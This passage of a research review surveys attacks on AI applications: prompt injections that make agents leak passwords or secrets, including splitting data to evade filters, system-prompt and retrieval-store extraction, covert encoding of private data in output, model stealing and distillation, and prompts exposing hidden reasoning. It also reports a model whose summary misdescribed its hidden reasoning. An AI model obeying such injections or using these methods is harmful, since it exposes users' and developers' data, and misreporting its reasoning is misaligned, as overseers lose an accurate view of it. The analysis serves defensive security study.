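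The researchers tested six models with four versions of the injection: one asked for personal data but not a password, one for only a password, and two for a password and one or two other details. On average across the four versions, about 20% of attacks succeeded against most models, and 40% succeeded against Llama 4.

Leak rates varied widely by kind of data, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of attempts when the injection did not mention a password, and in none when it asked for the password alone. All the other models except Llama 4 also leaked nothing when the injection asked only for the password.

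When an injection asked for a password and an account balance together, models often refused to give the password but disclosed the balance. The study counted this as a successful attack because some private data had leaked. When the injection asked for the password and one extra detail, only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 4 disclosed the password, in three (18.75%) and two (12.5%) of the 16 tasks respectively. When it asked for two extra details, most of the models leaked the password at least occasionally.

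Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training probably explains the pattern, though they did not test this. That explanation fits the partial refusals, in which the models withheld one item and sent the rest. A model that had identified the request as an attack would have sent nothing. The word "password" apparently triggered these refusals, not the fact that a stranger would receive the email. An account balance is less likely to trigger a refusal, because a banking agent routinely handles balances and often needs to mention them.

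Similarly, in ShadowLeak, Deep Research would not put readable personal details into a web address but sent the same details once it had encoded them. In both cases, the agent's caution depended on what the data looked like rather than on whether the recipient had any right to it. The office assistant's refusal to send passwords is therefore no evidence that it would protect a contract or a customer list.

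Whether an attack succeeded also depended on what the user had asked for. Alizadeh and colleagues added 32 tasks, for a total of 48, and tested GPT-4o on the full set. Attacks succeeded about 15% of the time. They worked more often when the customer had asked for account information or help with security alerts, and less often when she wanted to transfer money. The researchers attribute this to how closely looking up personal data for the customer resembles looking it up for an attacker. An AI office assistant that mostly finds and reports information would be more exposed for the same reason.

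### Leaks that leave no trace in the answer

In the banking study, the attacker's text arrived in data that the agent needed for its task. *Silent Egress*, a February 2026 study by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, examined text that the user may never see. When a link appears in the conversation, many assistants automatically fetch the page's title, description and contents. The description is usually invisible to someone reading the page, but the assistant's code adds it to the context window.

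The researchers built an agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model they ran on their own computers, and put a made-up secret in its context. The user always asked the agent to summarize a web page. The researchers varied which of four places on the page held the injection, whether they served the page directly or through redirects, and whether the injection told the agent to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in total.

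The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs (88%), but never in 120 runs with harmless pages. The position of the injection made little difference when the agent had to send the secret whole, and redirects had little effect.

| Instruction to the agent | Runs | Runs that reached the attacker's server | Runs in which the first request contained recognisable secret data |
|---|---|---|---|
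| Send the secret whole | 240 | 238 (99%) | 97% |
| Send it in four pieces | 240 | 185 (77%) | 26% |

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable, probably because the small model had to keep track of several steps. The 77% figure includes every run in which at least one request arrived, not only those in which the attacker received all four pieces. Splitting also made each request look less suspicious, because a filter that searches for a complete key finds only fragments. Like ZombieAgent, the method defeats checks that examine one request at a time.

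In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent gave the user a normal summary with no sign of the leak. A test that checks only the agent's answers would have missed nearly all of these thefts. Lan and colleagues detected them by recording the traffic to the attacker's server.

The 88% figure comes from an agent that the researchers deliberately made easy to attack. It had a minimal system prompt, already had the secret in its context, and could send requests anywhere. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models might do worse, because they follow instructions better and use tools more reliably, but they tested only one model. The low success rates that Ye and colleagues found for ordinary injections in web pages suggest otherwise. *Silent Egress* is better evidence of how completely a leak can escape the user's notice than of how often leaks would occur in a commercial product.

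## What can a user extract from the application itself?

An attacker who is the application's user may want the developer's system prompt, the documents that retrieval adds to the context window, or text that the model memorised in training. The model's answer appears on the attacker's own screen, so controls on outgoing traffic make no difference. Outsiders who steal data through someone else's assistant, by contrast, have to get it out of a session they cannot see.

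### The system prompt

The system prompt is in the context window whenever the model answers, so the model can copy it as easily as it can copy the user's own words. The copy doesn't have to be exact to be useful. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) defines a leak to include reconstructions that preserve the prompt's meaning, whether they take one question or several.

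Many developers add a sentence to the prompt that forbids the model to disclose the prompt, but the user's request also influences the response. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. As the model began its response, attention shifted from the prohibition towards the attacker's request.

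The same researchers ran a field test on 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. They sent each application a set of known attack queries, ten times each. By their count, 1,064 applications (89%) leaked their system prompts, with rates from 81% to 93.5% depending on the platform. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions against disclosure, so these instructions often fail. Whether they reduce leaks at all is unclear, because nobody knows how many of the applications that did not leak also had them.

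A model asked for its system prompt can make one up, so Yang and colleagues asked the developers they could reach to confirm the output. Otherwise, they counted the output as a leak only if the same content appeared in at least seven of ten replies and two researchers agreed that it was a leak. Invented text would probably vary more than that, but consistency is weaker evidence than a developer's confirmation.

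*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported extracting system prompts from all 41 commercial models tested, but the evidence was weak because success meant only that repeated attempts and different techniques produced similar text. Only Grok gave the actual wording of a prompt. For 68% of the models, the output was a basic identity and some general guidelines, which a model could easily have learned in training. Eleven models named the wrong company as their developer, which no company would write in its own system prompt, and six of those never named the right one. Zheng and colleagues accept that their score measures agreement between attempts, not accuracy.

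The evidence is stronger where the extracted prompt could be compared with the real one. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.89 for Grok's published prompt, 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. In a separate test on four models with known prompts, an instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average similarity only from 0.72 to 0.68. A long description of known attack techniques lowered it to 0.59.

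To avoid counting invented text as a leak, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in a system prompt that forbade the model to reveal it in any form. They counted an attack as successful only if the exact code appeared in a reply. A researcher steered an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which attacked 363 text models from the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through one interface. The agent got the code from 296 of them (82%, or 86% excluding the 17 models it could not test).

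These figures count a model as leaking if any attempt succeeded, so they don't give the odds that a single attempt works. The code was also meaningless, and a model might guard a real API key more carefully, as agents did with passwords in the banking study by Alizadeh and colleagues. More than half of the successes involved a language other than English, usually French, but this is poor evidence that models are especially vulnerable in French. The agent tried a translation technique first, and each model left the test once it had leaked, so the models that leaked most easily counted as successes for that technique.

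### What a leaked prompt is worth

Yang and colleagues sorted the contents of the leaked prompts:

| Content | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| Task instructions and operating rules | 100% |
| Workflows, including how the application calls its tools | 5.1% |
| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% |
| Developers' personal details | 2.9% |
| Access secrets, such as API keys | 1.6% |
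| Internal rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% |

Access secrets are the most serious thing a user can extract, and roughly 17 applications contained them. One popular travel planner had the key to a mapping service in its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense.

Serpa and colleagues quote OWASP's view that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or serve as a security control. If so, the travel planner's developers should not have put the key there, and leaking a properly written prompt should do little harm. Some companies already work this way. xAI publishes Grok's prompt, and Zheng and colleagues got the prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by asking the agent for it. Others had already recovered prompts for its subagents from the software package that users install.

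Even a prompt without passwords can help an attacker. It may name the application's tools, the parameters they accept, the data sources behind them and the conditions under which the model refuses. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in the coding agent Windsurf, where attackers could use details from the prompt to send out configuration files through a tool meant to read web addresses. The tool lacked adequate protection, so keeping the prompt secret would have made the flaw harder to find but would not have fixed it.

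Zheng and colleagues call prompt extraction the reconnaissance stage of a larger attack. Brodt and colleagues place reconnaissance after the injection, but an attacker with an ordinary account can do it first, by extracting the prompt in their own session and learning the tools' names before writing an email that attacks another customer. This reconnaissance leaves no trace in the victim's session, which may partly explain why Brodt and colleagues recorded reconnaissance only once.

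OWASP's advice is sound for a developer deciding what to write in a prompt. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore leaks, because a leak saves the attacker a lot of guessing. Leaks also cause commercial loss, since every leaked prompt in the field test contained enough of the application's logic for a competitor to copy it.

### The documents behind retrieval

To extract documents from a retrieval store, an attacker needs a question that makes the search fetch the right passages and an instruction that makes the model copy them out. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) calls these the information and the command. The attacker then varies the question to reach passages that earlier answers missed.

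Suppose the attacker wants a set of documents D* from a store D, and receives the answers A₁, …, A_T. Qi and colleagues describe the goal as maximising

φ(A₁ ∪ … ∪ A_T, D*) − λφ(A₁ ∪ … ∪ A_T, D \ D*),

where φ measures how much of the documents the answers cover, in wording or in meaning, and λ sets the penalty for collecting documents the attacker doesn't want. An attacker who wants everything sets D* = D, and the second term disappears.

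Researchers built the store, so they can check the output against it directly. Qi and colleagues used medical questions and answers, emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, text from Harry Potter, and an encyclopedia of Pokémon, and generated the output with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, LLaMA and Qwen models. The check is less certain for public texts because a model may reproduce a passage of Harry Potter from its training data, so a match does not prove that the passage came from the store.

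The command is the easiest part of the attack for a defence to recognise. An application can screen out questions that ask for verbatim text, or tell the model to summarise what it retrieves. Newer attacks therefore omit the command. *Connect the Dots* (2026) studies attackers who start with only a rough idea of the store's subject, ask ordinary questions and reconstruct its contents from the answers. *SNAPRAG* (2026) describes an earlier method in which the attacker's own language model writes natural-sounding questions and keeps changing their underlying concepts.

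This kind of attack involves no prompt injection, because the application answers each question as its developer intended. The damage depends on what the store contains. If it holds repair manuals, each answer may be harmless while the full collection is worth stealing, so the developer can limit how many questions one account may ask. A limit is not enough for patient records, because the search should not return even one of them to a stranger.

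### Text memorised in training

Models memorise some of their training text, and an attacker can sometimes make them output it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gave ChatGPT an endlessly repetitive task that eventually made it stop its usual chat behaviour and print passages from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. To make sure the model hadn't made the passages up, they counted only long exact matches with a huge collection of existing web text. OpenAI later blocked the request.

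Retrieval lets companies use private documents without training a model on them, so protecting those documents is largely a question of access control. The older risk of memorisation remains when a company fine-tunes a model, or trains it further, on its own files. File permissions no longer apply to anything the model has memorised, so any user of the model may be able to extract it.

Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, briefly report fine-tuning a model of 1.3 billion parameters on company documents and then guessing, with 90% precision, whether particular snippets had been in the training data. This is easier than extraction, because the attacker already has the snippet and only wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Training the model with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single document,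 reduced precision to about 50%, no better than chance. The protected model also gave vague answers to people who were entitled to precise ones.

### Secrets assembled from harmless answers

Balashov and colleagues focus on an attacker who never asks for the secret itself. They simulated a company assistant similar to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The assistant had access to internal documents and email and was told not to disclose confidential material. An insider without clearance asked it a series of mild questions, each building on the last answer.

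Their argument comes from information theory. Let S be the secret and H(S) the attacker's initial uncertainty about it, in bits. The total leak from the answers O₁, …, O_T is the sum of what each adds to the ones before it:

I(S; O₁, …, O_T) = Σₜ I(S; Oₜ | O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁).

If no answer adds more than ℓ bits, the attacker needs at least H(S)/ℓ answers to recover the secret S. For a random nine-digit project code, H(S) is log₂ 10⁹, or about 29.9 bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 30 questions are enough if each one halves the remaining possibilities and the model answers truthfully. A filter that searches each answer for a nine-digit number would miss this attack, because each answer is only "yes" or "no". To catch it, the application would have to track the whole conversation, and perhaps several conversations.

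The mathematics is standard, but the paper's evidence is weak. Balashov and colleagues do not name the model they attacked, and the paper lacks the evaluation section promised in its introduction. It also cites a paper on watermarking as the source of an unrelated defence. In one headline result, the attack reconstructed a 500-word report with 90% accuracy over 20 turns. That is more than 20 correct words per turn, so the answers must have given away whole phrases, which makes the result a poor example of tiny leaks adding up.

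The attack also requires the application to put a document the user isn't allowed to read into the context window. If the search enforces the user's permissions, the answers cannot depend on that document, so the sum is zero.

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) test the same idea much better in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*. They told eight commercial models to keep a random number secret, and all eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then asked for unrelated things, such as lists of numbers of the same length, and trained small models to infer the secret from the answers.

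The researchers attribute the leak mainly to what they call suppression. A model that must protect the number 47 tends to leave 47 out of its lists, and the gap becomes noticeable after enough lists. With the best combination of requests and decoder, they recovered every two-digit secret in the test set from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, they recovered 82% from Claude and 44% from Gemini, but nothing measurable from GPT-5.4 nano or Grok 4.1 Fast.

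Stern warnings could increase leakage. On Claude, the share of digits recovered was 5% with a one-line instruction (chance would give 10%) and 64% with a long confidentiality policy. Gemini leaked heavily whatever the wording.

An injection can create a stronger signal by making the model encode private data in its output. Fairoze and colleagues put a nine-digit US Social Security number in the files of a personal assistant and got the model to encode the digits in its punctuation. They recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials on Claude and 29 of 70 on Gemini, although neither model ever revealed it on request. Claude usually wrote out the number in plain text before encoding it, so a simple filter could have caught it, but Gemini never wrote it out.

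The researchers also tried to use Claude's answers to routine tasks to detect which personal facts were in its context. At the same false-alarm rate, their trained classifier found 14% of the facts that were present, compared with 8% for a model that looked for them in the text. The improvement is real but small, and it is based on one user's profile.

An attacker can recover a secret number from ordinary answers only if they know which model the application uses and how long the number is, and only if the developer has told the model to protect that number. A PIN or a discount code in a system prompt could meet those conditions. Fairoze and colleagues did not test free text, such as a contract.

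## Does stealing a model by querying it need prompt injection?

Model extraction means querying a model to copy some or all of its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or to build a separate model that behaves like it. *JudgeStealer* (2026) calls recovering a model's internal parts "component extraction" and imitating its behaviour "functionality extraction". Neither needs prompt injection. The attacker is usually a customer who sends requests that the service accepts and records the responses. Injection could still help with a few specific obstacles.

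### Solving for the parameters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked services on which customers trained small models and let others query them. One common type, logistic regression, takes a list x of d numbers and returns a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where w is a list of d weights and β is one more number. Rearranging gives

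log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

The attacker chooses x and sees p, so each query gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns. With d + 1 random queries, the attacker can almost always solve for all of them.

The researchers trained models in their own Amazon accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. They copied one in 70 seconds with 650 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. The attack relied on precise probabilities from the service. When a service returned only the predicted category, the researchers could still make copies that matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

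### One layer of a commercial language model

A large language model has billions of parameters in many layers, with non-linear steps in between, so nobody can solve for all of them this way. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) targeted only the last layer.

By the time a model is ready to choose the next token, it has reduced the text so far to a hidden vector g, a list of h numbers. The last layer is a matrix W with h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. It turns g into a score for every token:

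s = Wg.

A fixed formula then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector h. In Meta's LLaMA models, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, while h has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries.

Suppose the attacker collects the scores for n prompts and places them side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. H has only h rows, so its rank cannot exceed h, and multiplying by W cannot raise it:

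rank(Q) ≤ h.

As the attacker sends more prompts, the rank of Q rises until it reaches h and then stops, which reveals the hidden size.

Take a model with h = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), and let three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). The attacker sees only the scores:

s₁ = (1, 2, 3, 0)

s₂ = (3, 1, 4, 5)

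s₃ = (5, 5, 10, 5)

The first two are independent, but s₃ = 2s₁ + s₂. Any fourth score vector would also be a combination of s₁ and s₂, so the attacker concludes that h = 2.

The attacker has also learned most of what there is to know about W. Placed side by side, s₁ and s₂ form the matrix WG, where G is a 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker knows WG but not G. A model with WG as its last layer and G⁻¹g as its hidden vector would give the same scores, so the attacker cannot tell the two models apart from the scores alone. This is called knowing W up to a linear change of basis.

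Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much the columns vary in each independent direction. Commercial interfaces also hid most of the scores. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to any token's score. The researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores by pushing a few tokens at a time into the top five.

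With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested five models that were available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that every hidden size they recovered was exactly right, including 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Copying the last layers of those two models cost less than $20. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only the hidden size, and estimated that the queries needed to copy the last layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other. By the time they published in March 2024, OpenAI and Google had changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

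The prompts in this attack can be random text. They don't have to mislead the model, because the attacker uses only numbers the interface returns and a setting it offers to every user.

The result was also limited to one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go further. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper, but it recovers only how many dimensions the hidden vectors really vary in there, not the layer's weights.

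### How distillation copies behaviour

An attacker who wants a competing product doesn't need the parameters. In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, divide the unauthorised kind into four stages:

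1. The attacker collects or writes prompts that cover the abilities to be copied, such as maths problems or coding tasks.
2. The attacker sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. The attacker trains the student on the pairs of prompts and answers.
4. The attacker tests the student on new problems.

In the simplest form of stage three, training adjusts the student's parameters to minimise

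−Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | qᵢ),

where P(rᵢ | qᵢ) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer rᵢ after the prompt qᵢ. The smaller the sum, the more likely the student is to write what the teacher wrote. The attacker needs only the teacher's text, so hiding the scores does nothing to prevent this.

Liu and colleagues compared six methods of distilling a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (the teacher) into an 8-billion-parameter one (the student), using 1,000 queries for each method. Model Leeching, which keeps only the bare answer from each response, reached an average accuracy of 61% on six benchmarks, about level with the best. But its student's responses were the least similar to the teacher's, with a score of 0.07. QEDKS had the highest similarity score, 0.35, but only 59% accuracy. A student can therefore solve the same problems as its teacher without imitating it closely. The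 comparison has no score for the 8-billion-parameter model before training, so it doesn't show how much of the 61% came from the teacher.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

OpenAI told a US House committee on 12 February 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was distilling OpenAI's models using new methods designed to evade OpenAI's defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Google disclosed an attack on its Gemini model involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

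Anthropic published the most detailed allegation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on 23 February 2026. The company accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

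Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The sample prompt Anthropic gives is an ordinary request for careful data analysis. It became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

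Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the supporting records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the findings, because it uses them to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

In April, the White House also accused China-based entities of "industrial-scale" distillation in a memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. China has since threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the allegations to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Both responses came from the Chinese state,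 not the accused companies.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. Some of its details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1 early that year.

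Anthropic's own September report accused seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers than in February. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) relays these figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | One method Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | adding a fixed instruction to each request to expose Claude's reasoning |
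| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | forwarding requests that users sent through third-party tools |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | June to July | rotating fraudulent accounts to collect reasoning |

These counts measure traffic, not what a student model learned from it. Alibaba also used Claude for its own engineering work, according to Anthropic, and a forwarded request gave a Moonshot customer an answer and may also have given Moonshot training data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify how large a role distillation plays in China's AI sector. The agencies base their inference that distillation is central on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weaker evidence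 than a comparison of models trained with and without the copied answers would be.

### Where injection could help

The companies in these reports mostly had to get accounts and avoid detection, and an injection doesn't help someone who can already send requests do either. An injection might help more in four situations.

A product may limit its model to one subject. If a shop's support chatbot runs on an expensive model but answers only questions about orders, a user could try direct injection to make it solve maths problems instead, at the shop's expense. Strangers used direct injection in this way to take the recruitment bot on Twitter off its subject and make it threaten the president. For distillation, though, buying access to the model is simpler, and the shop's system prompt doesn't influence the answers.

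The joint advisory reports one case of this general kind, in which MiniMax used prompt injections to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. The agencies do not say how MiniMax did this or whether it worked. The sentence follows a description of MiniMax using Claude Code for internal software development, so the injections may have been unrelated to collecting training data.

Attackers may also want something the interface hides, especially the reasoning trace, which is the step-by-step text a model generates before its answer. Traces are valuable training data, and the evidence that crafted instructions help is much stronger for extracting them. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and the fixed instruction in Alibaba's requests had a similar purpose. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary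 LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) recovered hidden reasoning from the services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

"Injection" is probably the wrong word for what Alibaba did. Its operators wrote the whole request themselves, so they did not override another developer's or user's instructions. They made Claude disclose something Anthropic wanted it to withhold, which is closer to a jailbreak. An attacker does not always need such a request, either. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) generated useful substitutes for the hidden reasoning traces from ordinary answers and summaries.

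An interface also hides the system prompt. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that prompt leaks make extraction from agents a more serious threat. A leaked prompt helps someone copy an application but doesn't directly help them copy the underlying model.

Injection might, in principle, let an attacker send queries through someone else's account. The victim would pay, and the provider would see only a legitimate customer. Distillers used illegally obtained API keys and stolen credit cards, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a Hacker News article. In a separate case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals stole companies' AI keys from their software vendors and used one for about three weeks to attack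 other organisations, not to distil a model. Anthropic also lists injection of OpenClaw and of LiteLLM, a gateway that connects software to many models, among the methods of opportunistic criminals, but none of these accounts traces a stolen key to an injection.

Taking over a stranger's assistant without getting a key would also be an awkward way to collect training data, because every answer would have to leave the victim's session through an image, a web request or some other leak. A reseller with thousands of accounts returns the answers directly to the attacker.

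An attacker could also inject prompts into an agent that can read the model's weight files, which hold its parameters. This would give the attacker an exact copy of the whole model, which none of the query attacks on language models described above achieved. But this would be ordinary file theft, and the agent would have to be inside the company that stores the weights and have permission to open them. A customer's office assistant can't open them because it only sends requests to the model. In February, Anthropic described querying through fraudulent accounts, not stolen weights.

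The size of the weights is another obstacle. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes. An agent that could put 2,000 bytes into each web address would need 70 million requests to send it all, so the attacker would need an agent that can upload large files or run code. A password or API key fits into a single request, which makes an agent that can read credentials a much more realistic target than one that can read weights.

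### What providers can do, and what it costs other customers

Providers can restrict the numbers they return. The last-layer attack cost about ten times less when the attacker could set a bias and see log-probabilities in the same request, so Carlini and colleagues suggest forbidding that combination while allowing each feature separately. Removing the bias setting would be safer, but some developers use it to control the form of a model's output. Adding random noise to the scores could also prevent the attack, but might make the model less useful. These restrictions don't prevent distillation, which works without any of these numbers.

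Checks on accounts address distillation more directly. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters most often used those routes. Genuine students, researchers and founders now face the same checks. The three agencies also advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, although an honest company moving a popular product to a new provider would look much the same on its first day.

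Other defences look for patterns in the traffic. Each request in a distillation campaign may be plausible, but *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) argues that weak signs accumulate over a series of requests. When Liu and colleagues tested this detector, it recognised QEDKS, which generates its own questions from templates and follow-ups, but it could barely tell normal use from ordinary-looking queries drawn from a fixed collection. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded real customers' requests, which would produce this kind of ordinary-looking traffic. A provider also has to compare requests across customers to find a campaign spread over thousands of accounts, and Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling queries creates significant privacy risks.

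The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make them less useful as training data. A customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it. The benefit is uncertain too. Liu and colleagues tested three ways of altering answers, and the most consistent one reduced the student model's performance only modestly. Another, called ADS, worked against one distillation method, QEDKS, but had little effect on two others.

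A provider could instead try to prove afterwards that a rival copied its model, by hiding a statistical signal in its answers that a student model would pick up in training. In the same tests, the signals often failed to show up in the student. A method that compares the two models' responses to diagnostic questions did not reliably rank copied models above unrelated ones. An attacker can also rewrite the answers before training. Translating them into French and back weakened one signal, but it lowered the students' accuracy by between 5 and 11 percentage points across the three signals tested.

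Some distillers avoid the provider's checks by buying logs of other people's conversations. Tom's Hardware reports that the logs come from legitimate accounts, so the provider may not notice anything unusual about the accounts or their traffic.

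## Can crafted prompts expose reasoning that a provider hides?

Providers of reasoning models usually hide the reasoning trace and return only an answer, sometimes with a short summary. Researchers got around this in three ways in 2026. They prompted a model to repeat its reasoning in the visible answer, trained a separate model to reconstruct the reasoning from the answer, which required no crafted prompt, and used a weaker model to read out encrypted reasoning that the provider had sent to the customer. The third method probably gave the most accurate copies, but it depended on a flaw that providers have since largely fixed.

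### Why a reasoning trace teaches more than an answer

Suppose a teacher model calculates 17 × 24. A student model trained only on the answer, 408, has to learn to produce it in one step. The teacher's reasoning trace includes the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408. Training on the trace teaches the student each of these steps and to write out its working before it answers. Everything it writes is added to its context window and helps it with the next step.

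With x for the question, t for the trace and y for the answer, adding traces changes the quantity that distillation minimises for each example from −log P(y | x) to

−log P(t | x) − log P(y | x, t).

The added term covers every token of the reasoning, of which there can be thousands. The student can also predict the answer more easily when it has the reasoning as input.

Providers hide reasoning traces mainly to stop competitors from using them for distillation. Traces can also contain private data or harmful details that the model leaves out of its answer. When Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 about cars that are easy to steal, it gave the user only safe advice for car makers, but its hidden reasoning covered the weaknesses that thieves exploit. A company could train the model to avoid such subjects in its reasoning too, but the researchers warn that this might make the reasoning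 less useful for monitoring the model.

When a provider hides the trace, users have to trust the summary. In one case, Opus 4.8 began its hidden reasoning on a competition problem by stating the answer from memory, but the summary described an orderly solution.

### Prompting a model to repeat its reasoning

*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called Reasoning Exposure Prompting. The attacker's prompt contains a few worked examples with the reasoning written in the visible answer, followed by a new question. The attacker generates the examples with their own model, so they need no reasoning traces from the victim model. Examples formatted like program output worked better than plain text. The researchers suspect that models learn to withhold reasoning mainly in ordinary conversation.

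The researchers mainly attacked Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download and run, so they could record the hidden reasoning and compare it with what the user would see. A system prompt told the model to keep its reasoning inside a marked block, which the researchers assumed a provider would remove. Commercial models have stronger protection because their providers also train them to refuse requests for their reasoning.

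For each question, Lu and colleagues compared the hidden trace from a normal run, the hidden trace under the attack and the visible trace under the attack. If the visible trace matches the hidden trace from the same attack, the model has disclosed its reasoning. But if that hidden trace differs from the normal one, the prompt has also changed how the model reasons. The researchers measured overlap with ROUGE-L, which gives a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They used a plain request to repeat the reasoning as the baseline. The results for Qwen3-14B on 500 questions were:

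| Measure | Plain request | Exposure prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of visible trace and hidden trace under the same prompt | 0.132 | 0.482 |
| Overlap of visible trace and normal hidden trace | 0.162 | 0.288 |
| Overlap of normal hidden trace and hidden trace under the prompt | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| Answer match rate | 38.6% | 33.8% |

The attack made the visible text much closer to the hidden reasoning, but it also changed that reasoning and lowered the answer match rate. Whether a model appears vulnerable can depend on which reasoning its visible text is compared with. Lu and colleagues call another model, Qwen3.6-27B, "essentially immune" because its visible traces had little in common with its normal reasoning. Yet those traces overlapped with its hidden reasoning under the attack about as much as Qwen3-14B's did.

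A further test casts more doubt on how much of its hidden reasoning the model disclosed. The researchers ran the attack several times on each question and compared each visible trace with the hidden traces from all the runs. For Qwen3-14B, visible traces overlapped almost as much with hidden traces from other runs (0.181) as with those from the same run (0.197). The same-run overlap was also far below the 0.482 in the main test. The model may have partly solved the problem again in its visible answer instead of copying its hidden reasoning.

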